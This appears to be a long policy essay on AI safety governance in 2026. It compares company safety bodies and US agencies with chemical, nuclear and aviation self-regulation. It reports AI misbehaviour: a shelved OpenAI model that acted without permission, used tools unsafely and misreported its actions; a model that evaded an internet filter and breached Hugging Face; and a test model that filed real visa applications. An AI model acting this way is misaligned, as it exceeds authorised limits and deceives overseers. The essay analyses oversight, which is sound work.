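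The Trust can lose its board majority through a single vacancy. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, which left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he could have decided a vote that split the two groups. The trustees were responsible for the delay, since they had the right to fill the seat.

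The trustees are distinguished, but none works in AI safety by profession. In October 2026 they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also reports that a fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. No evidence suggests that the prospect of this job affected his judgement as a trustee. But trustees who might later want to work at the company have a reason not to anger its managers, even if they own no shares.

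*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. The board's separate safety and risk committee has more relevant experience. One of its two members, Vas Narasimhan, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis and, according to Anthropic, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. The other, Chris Liddell, is a former White House official.

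Anthropic's closest equivalent to NASA's technical authority is its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, since rewritten, this officer and the chief executive jointly made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. That month, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and theoretical physicist. As chief science officer, Kaplan also oversaw the development of Anthropic's models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Turcotte objected to the same combination of roles at NASA.

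Kaplan also has a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 242 million shares in his name. They were worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price given in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), so a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost him about $200 million on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so his personal share of that loss would be roughly $40 million. On the other hand, Kaplan understands the models, and a co-founder is harder to dismiss or ignore than a hired safety officer. NASA's safety staff lacked that standing, though they also had less money at stake.

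### Google DeepMind's internal councils

In April 2025 Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, described a more conventional arrangement in which company executives led two councils. It said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and machine learning researcher, led one that studied the risks of highly capable AI and recommended safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, chaired the other, which reviewed projects against Google's principles.

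The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework included a way to block a release. A model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had accepted its safety case. The framework did not name that body, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its members were also responsible for the launch.

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust | Google DeepMind's councils |
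|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | To the nonprofit's board | Separate from management | To the company's leaders |
| Control over membership | The nonprofit's board, which largely overlaps with the company's | Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors | Company management |
| Stop authority | Can halt a release; power over training and tests is unclear | Acts through directors; may also block some decisions | An unnamed body must accept the safety case |
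| Budget and staff | The company must supply them; no dedicated staff known | Not known | Provided by the company |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release, and Anthropic's Trust has the most influence over who runs the company. The Columbia board wanted control of the technical requirements combined with funding from outside the programme, and neither body has both.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

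On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The announcement came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

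Jain explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. The model fell short in keeping to the tasks users had authorised and telling them what it had done, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave a false account of its actions. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them.

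Jain also described a trade-off for OpenAI, which wanted a model that would persist with difficult tasks but had to keep that persistence from leading to unauthorised action, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model that got past an internet filter on 20 September was a different one.

None of these accounts identifies who made the decision. The Safety and Security Committee may have ordered it, or the Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it to Altman, who agreed. Or managers may have dropped the release before either body had to act. The decision can't have been one of the two formal delays that Kolter described, because he testified in May, before this decision.

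How much power safety staff had in this case depends on whether Altman wanted to release the model. If he did and the committee stopped him, its authority to stop a release works. If he agreed with Jain, safety staff can persuade the chief executive, but they might fail next time. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since the model's faults would have annoyed paying customers. A better test would be a model that customers love but that endangers only people who don't use it.

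Not For Private Gain had already asked OpenAI to disclose in its first annual report on its mission when and how the committee had halted or delayed models. A useful disclosure about GPT-6.1 Astra would include the test results and the threshold the model missed, and would state who had the final say.

### What departing safety staff have said

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. The previous summer, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Within two weeks OpenAI formed its first safety committee, which included Altman.

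Leike's complaint about computing power is more useful than his remark about products because it concerns one of the four tests, and the company could have answered it with figures. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, to lead similar research, which is some reason for caution, although he may have moved because he believed what he had said.

Later departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both at the company and in himself, but he did not describe any safety decision that managers had overruled. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the July breach. Not For Private Gain mentions this among signs that the breach was foreseeable,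 but the timing alone is weak evidence, because people leave jobs for many reasons and a departure can't show what someone knew.

Resignations also give a skewed sample. Employees who think their company is careful have little reason to write public letters about it, while unhappy ones may be bound by confidentiality. Until May 2024, some employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit documents. Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from those terms. So the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

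### Staff as a check on their own employers

Employees who stay may have more influence. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers are the most important check on AI companies because so few people can do their work. Researchers also see problems early, and a company that loses them may fall behind. The essay concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the budgets and that others will replace those who resign.

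A staff letter can work only if executives fear the consequences of ignoring it. Signing one doesn't give employees access to test results or the right to delay a model. The essay suggests more durable powers, such as a staff representative on the board or a works council, a body that managers must consult before certain decisions. These would give employees a way to object without resigning.

In the strongest demonstration of staff power so far, OpenAI's employees overturned a decision by its board. In November 2023 the directors, who alone could remove the chief executive, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Whatever the merits of the dismissal, many employees owned stakes that would lose value if the company collapsed, so their interests were closer to investors'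 than to the public's.

Anthropic has given its employees a vote through a class of shares that carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing to mean that employees and founders voting together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees worried about a reckless founder could refuse to join such a vote. But if trustees tried to halt a profitable model, some of the employees asked to overrule them would have savings that depended on the model's success.

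## What happened when other industries led their own safety work?

A trust or a safety committee can restrain only its own company. Some older industries tried broader arrangements. American chemical manufacturers wrote a common code of conduct, nuclear operators created a body to inspect one another's plants, and Congress let aircraft makers do part of the regulator's work. The results varied widely, and researchers have measured some of them far better than anyone has yet measured AI safety.

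### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

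The codes listed practices for companies to follow but didn't set targets. Each company set its own, so it could in principle satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Companies also assessed their own progress, with no outside check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently broke the rules, but it expelled nobody in its first decade.

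In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only about 130 of the companies took part in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but these were large firms that owned roughly a third of the plants. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of emissions that federal law requires plants to report.

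Adding up pounds of emissions would treat arsenic like rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. The weight was 1 divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report as an emergency. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 2 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would therefore score:

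2 × 1 + 10,000 × 1/5,000 = 4

They then compared each plant's score with the score they would expect from a plant of the same size, in the same branch of the industry, that year. A company's result was the average of these comparisons across its plants, weighted by each plant's share of the company's production. Comparing similar plants kept a company from looking dirty just because it was large or made a dirty product.

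Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. A stricter analysis compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and found no significant effect, but it had little data because few companies joined or left in those years. King and Lenox therefore did not firmly conclude that the programme made members worse, but they found no evidence that it made them better.

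The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but this does not prove that Responsible Care worked. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued to improve at their old pace. This may be because membership shielded companies from criticism and campaigners turned their attention to non-members.

Later research on pollution is, if anything, less favourable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of that decline.

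The same two economists found a better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). Member plants had more serious accidents than other plants, but they were also larger and more hazardous. After allowing for these differences, the economists estimated that the programme cut members' accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. But the estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept, and a simpler method of matching similar plants gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

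Incentives can explain the difference between pollution and accidents, if it is real. An explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and raises its insurance premiums, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* adds that managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, but usually have to buy new equipment to cut pollution. The programme seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

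King was more hopeful in a later essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). He reported that the industry had responded to the criticism by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and that his newer research suggested these changes were helping. But two studies of the certification that became compulsory in 2005 found no such benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) detected no effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. Certifying that a company follows the listed practices does little good if those practices allow it to keep polluting.

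### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After a reactor partially melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. That December, the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members pay for it, and its board consists mainly of utility chief executives. It now has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million a year, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026), which INPO helped to write.

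*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives the fullest description of how INPO works. The commission investigated the 2010 spill and wanted the oil industry to learn from INPO, which inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire experts whom a government agency would struggle to afford.

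INPO gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. About 40% of plants received a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Utilities with poor grades from INPO faced higher insurance premiums as well as embarrassment. They insured their plants through a company they owned jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried.

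The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backed up INPO. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and inspected again, but was not satisfied with the company's response, and the plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to. Philadelphia Electric then proposed a plan for restarting it, which a panel convened by INPO condemned, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

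The regulator, the NRC, also kept its own inspectors. In 1991 GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found no evidence that the NRC substituted INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But it found that the NRC sometimes did not issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

US nuclear plants have had a good safety record since 1979. According to the oil spill commission, plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year, and radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. The commission credited INPO only "in part", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. INPO, the tighter rules or the added experience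 could each account for much of the improvement.

INPO's secrecy makes its contribution harder to judge. It keeps each plant's results private because it believes staff will speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. The public can see the overall trend but cannot check whether a high grade predicts fewer accidents. In 2021 INPO began replacing one of its regular inspections with a visit whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. This saves effort at good plants but makes the quality of the grades more important.

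### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it. It does not have enough engineers to check every part, and manufacturers often know their designs better than officials do. Congress therefore set up a programme that lets manufacturers do some of the certification. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

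Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after six minutes in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

The House transportation committee investigated for 18 months. Its announcement of the final report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, so its conclusions were not bipartisan, but they drew on many internal documents.

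Commercial pressure was part of the cause. Boeing cut costs to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). If pilots had needed simulator training to fly the new aircraft, Boeing could have lost up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, told reporters that Boeing staff had agreed at a 2013 meeting never to discuss MCAS outside the company, and that Boeing did not identify it to the FAA as a new system. According to CBS News, which carried his remarks, the committee also raised concerns in its report about pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA.

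The investigation found that experts had sometimes seen a problem, but that their knowledge did not reach anyone who would act on it. In 2016, for example, authorised representatives raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them, Business Jet Traveler reported. Under this arrangement, the FAA could learn what Boeing's experts knew only if those experts were willing to report bad news about their employer.

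FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The agency had the legal power it needed, since it could have refused to certify the aircraft. A later Senate Commerce Committee report, based on whistleblowers' accounts, found that the FAA offices overseeing manufacturers were still short of staff and that the risk of undue pressure remained.

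DeFazio said the 737 MAX "was compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported. Boeing had also withheld information about a dangerous condition that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond to within four seconds. The committee called this inexcusable but accepted that no rule had required Boeing to share the information.

Two crashes do not prove that delegation is always a mistake, since air travel became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers. An agency that tried to check everything itself might have missed different faults. The evidence is stronger against delegation when the regulator cannot tell whether the people working on its behalf have left something out.

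### The conditions for self-regulation

| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Boeing | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for poor safety | None in practice | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, shutdown by the regulator | The FAA could refuse a certificate | None from the industry; some from general and state law |
| Companies suffer from each other's accidents | Through reputation | Through reputation, insurance and regulation | Weakly, since a rival could gain orders | Through reputation and the threat of new laws |
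| A regulator able to check | For emissions | Yes | In law, but less so in practice | Not in the United States; partly in the European Union |
| Outcomes that outsiders can measure | Yes, for emissions | Yes for the industry, but plant grades are private | Mainly after a crash | No agreed measure |

Penalties and inspections depend on each other. If it costs a company c to follow a rule, an offender has a chance q of getting caught and the penalty is F, it pays to comply only when:

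q × F > c

Suppose compliance costs $50 million and the penalty for breaking the rule is $200 million. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the expected penalty is $40 million, and a company that considers only money will break the rule. If better inspection catches two in five, the expected penalty rises to $80 million, and the company will comply. But better inspection won't change the company's decision if there is no penalty, which may be another reason certification did so little for Responsible Care.

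AI companies do not meet this condition. The accord that six chief executives signed in September 2026 is voluntary, and no industry body can fine a company or stop it from training a model. No insurer has the power over them that the nuclear insurer has over utilities. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law also restricts how far competitors can punish one another. An exemption for safety agreements might help, but the chemical industry's record suggests that a voluntary code needs someone outside the industry to enforce it.

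Nuclear operators also had a strong reason to care about each other's mistakes. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the oil spill commission as saying that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". Devanney, a blogger hostile to the NRC, argues that money mattered more, because federal law in effect made each plant an insurer of the others. That is one writer's opinion about the founders' motives, but shared insurance would give every owner a direct stake in the worst plant.

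AI companies meet this condition in part. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face prompted a bill that would bind its competitors too, so they have a reason to want OpenAI to be careful. There are also few AI companies, which makes it harder for a careless one to hide than it was among 160 chemical companies. However, they compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear utilities in INPO's early years had a local monopoly. Suppose a rival's accident would cost an AI company $500 million through new rules and lost trust, but bring it $800 million in business from the rival's customers. The company would have no financial reason to help prevent the accident. A utility that couldn't take its neighbour's customers would only lose money from its neighbour's accident.

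A shared reputation is not enough to make an industry safer. Chemical companies shared one after Bhopal, and it gave them a reason to improve the industry's image whether or not they improved its conduct. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, in which each company is tempted to leave the effort to others because the whole industry suffers for a failure. AI developers also have less of their own property at risk than nuclear operators, because a nuclear accident destroys the owner's reactor, while an AI agent that breaks into another organisation leaves its developer's data centres intact.

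The third condition is a regulator that can find things out for itself. The oil spill commission gave two examples of what happens without one. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities avoided federal rules on coal ash by following a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

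No US agency can inspect an AI company or shut down its systems the way the NRC can with nuclear plants. August (2026), a professional AI auditor, writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that what outsiders learn about a system's failures generally depends on the goodwill of the people who built it. The European Union's incident reports are an improvement, but officials still need a way to discover incidents that nobody reported, which the FAA lacked at Boeing.

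Measurement may be the hardest condition to meet. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required companies to publish their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies publish no comparable figures, and the number of incidents they disclose depends on how hard they look for them. August reports that most of the organisations she audits keep no record of near misses, failures that someone caught before they did harm. Nuclear operators count every emergency shutdown, including the many that hurt nobody, so they can spot problems before a disaster.

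Safety statistics can also mislead. BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP had rewarded managers for preventing personal injuries, such as falls, and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An AI company could make the same mistake by measuring how often its model refuses dangerous requests but doing less to check whether its agents can escape from a test environment.

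Even if AI companies met all four conditions, they would have trouble copying INPO. A nuclear inspector on loan from another utility sees equipment similar to their own plant's and learns few commercially valuable secrets, but an inspector on loan from Anthropic to OpenAI would see the methods behind a competitor's next model. Reactors also change slowly enough for inspectors to agree on good practice and check every two years that plants follow it, whereas an AI company may train and release several models in that time.

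## Can governments supply leadership that is both expert and independent?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could check the nuclear industry's own inspections because it employed people who understood reactors. To check AI companies in the same way, a government would need people who understand the newest models, and most of those people have worked for the companies that build the models.

Hiring experts from AI companies creates conflicts of interest. A former employee may own stock in the company, hope to return to it or agree with it about which risks matter. Governments can make officials sell their stock, keep them out of decisions about a former employer and bar them from going back for a year or two. These rules don't change officials' views about risk, and they make a government job less attractive to people who could earn far more in industry.

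An agency can also keep a tester off work involving a former employer more easily than it can a director. Suppose it employs 12 testers, four from each of three companies. If nobody tests a former employer's models, eight people can still test each company's models. But a director from one of those companies would have to hand about a third of the agency's most sensitive decisions to a deputy.

An agency could instead hire only people who have never worked for an AI company, some of whom know a great deal. Sayash Kapoor, an academic who studies how to test AI agents, explains in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who didn't look at each step could miss a serious mistake along the way. But academics rarely see a model before release,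 so an agency that hired only from universities would have few people who had tested unreleased systems.

### The US testing centre under three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts its funding at $10 million and its staff at about a dozen. The institute had no regulatory powers and could test unreleased models only with the companies' permission. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements allowing such tests in August 2024.

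The centre's budget is still $10 million a year, which would pay for less than three weeks of OpenAI's search of its own records for further incidents.

An early dispute concerned Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led a team at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training models with human feedback. He later founded the nonprofit from which the testing group METR grew. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize threats to humanity's survival. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him head of AI safety in April.

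The reported objection was mainly to Christiano's priorities, not to any loyalty to OpenAI. It is reasonable to be concerned about the priorities of someone who helps choose what a public body tests. But the institute needed his technical experience, and could have limited the influence of his priorities by having people with different views choose the tests with him.

People also moved from government to industry. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been a White House economic adviser. She left the institute in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

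In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". The new name signalled a friendlier attitude to industry, but the centre kept its central task. Lutnick said it would continue to evaluate commercial models and make sure they met national security standards.

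The centre then lost two directors in about three months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the department picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

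According to a harsher account in The Washington Post, relayed by the trade publication MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal battle with the administration because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Burns had a conflict of interest because he had come from Anthropic, whose models he would be testing. The usual remedy would have been to keep him out of decisions about the company. His LinkedIn profile listed his time there, so officials could have considered it before they chose him. The department has not confirmed the Post's account, but if it is right, the administration's quarrel with Anthropic probably mattered more than any general rule about conflicts of interest.

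His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. He therefore had long experience managing government science and no obvious tie to an AI company. None of the jobs MeriTalk lists for him was in machine learning, though a director can rely on technical staff if the agency has them.

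Fall resigned after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* reports that a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when it announced him as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

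Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. That would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but it would not protect a director from dismissal unless the law also included that protection.

### Closer to the White House

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". That month the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the broadcaster CNA, which carried the story, an unnamed White House official said that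 coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

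Both predictions could come true. The centre's findings are of little use unless someone with power reads them, and staff in the White House have a better chance of being heard. The danger comes when the people who receive the findings also decide what the public may see.

The public can see less of the centre's work than it used to. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Some test results could help an attacker, which would justify withholding technical details. But the centre could probably still say which models it had tested and what kinds of problem it had found, just as the government publishes the results of car crash tests.

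NIST has continued to publish guidance, and on 16 October it joined the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Their central concept, as Hoefer (2026) describes it in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and thereby compromises the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system. An event does not count if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving.

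Under the practices, an event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company, and companies should also share near misses. The practices therefore fit the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test, better than Ted Lieu's kill switch bill does. This is good evidence that the government still has people who can write a technically careful rule. But companies are free to ignore the practices, and general guidance does not show how a particular model performed.

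Political officials, meanwhile, had shown that they could act against a model. In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that the controls in effect created a licensing system, and that his letter to the company ultimately led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Lutnick was a member of the president's cabinet, and he acted during a dispute between the administration and the company. A published assessment from an independent testing body would have helped outsiders judge whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the controls.

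### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The other members he named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

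Clayton is a lawyer who spent more than two decades at the firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up the cybersecurity practice. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, from 2017 to 2020. According to his official biography, cited in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in that time and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and recovered profits. He was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan.

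There is a good case for putting such a person in charge. The force has to get companies to report their failures, accept auditors and give their boards a duty to check compliance. Financial regulators have done this kind of work for decades, while most machine learning researchers have never done it. Clayton has also dealt with large companies that hired expensive lawyers to resist him. He does not need to know how to train models, as long as he can question the people who train them.

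Clayton's lack of a technical background matters more on the force than it did at the SEC, where he had a large staff of accountants, economists and lawyers, and laws that obliged companies to disclose their finances in a set form. The force is a group of officials with other full-time jobs, and the government's main testing centre has no permanent head. Accountants also broadly agree on how to measure a company's profit, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI agent is safe. If a company told Clayton that its model had passed every test, he would need advisers who could tell him whether the tests were any good.

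According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, Clayton also told CNBC in September that no American should think a pause in development was "a good strategy", because other countries would continue. Many people share that view, but it makes him less likely to welcome a finding that a pause is necessary. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that choosing Clayton and Michael means treating AI safety as a national security matter. He thinks this favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

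The force met formally for the first time on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It set up three committees:

- Michael's handles incident reporting and response.
- Kupor's covers critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson's covers law enforcement and responsibility.

Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The task force therefore has no enforcement power of its own, though some of its members run agencies that do. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* noted that the task force discussed no new laws or rules.

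The main study of AI risks went to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, under the venture capitalist David Sacks. Kupor is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and funds the campaign against AI regulation. Their backgrounds create at least as much of a conflict of interest as a researcher's former job at Anthropic. Sacks has supported the idea of a slowdown, so his background does not reliably predict his advice, but the administration seems not to apply the same rule to everyone.

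In October the force also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Anthropic had just admitted that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form failed to load. The demand was sensible, but no new law backed it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting at a meeting on 12 November. The Justice Department had set up its own task force a week earlier, but Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a unit aimed mainly at foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

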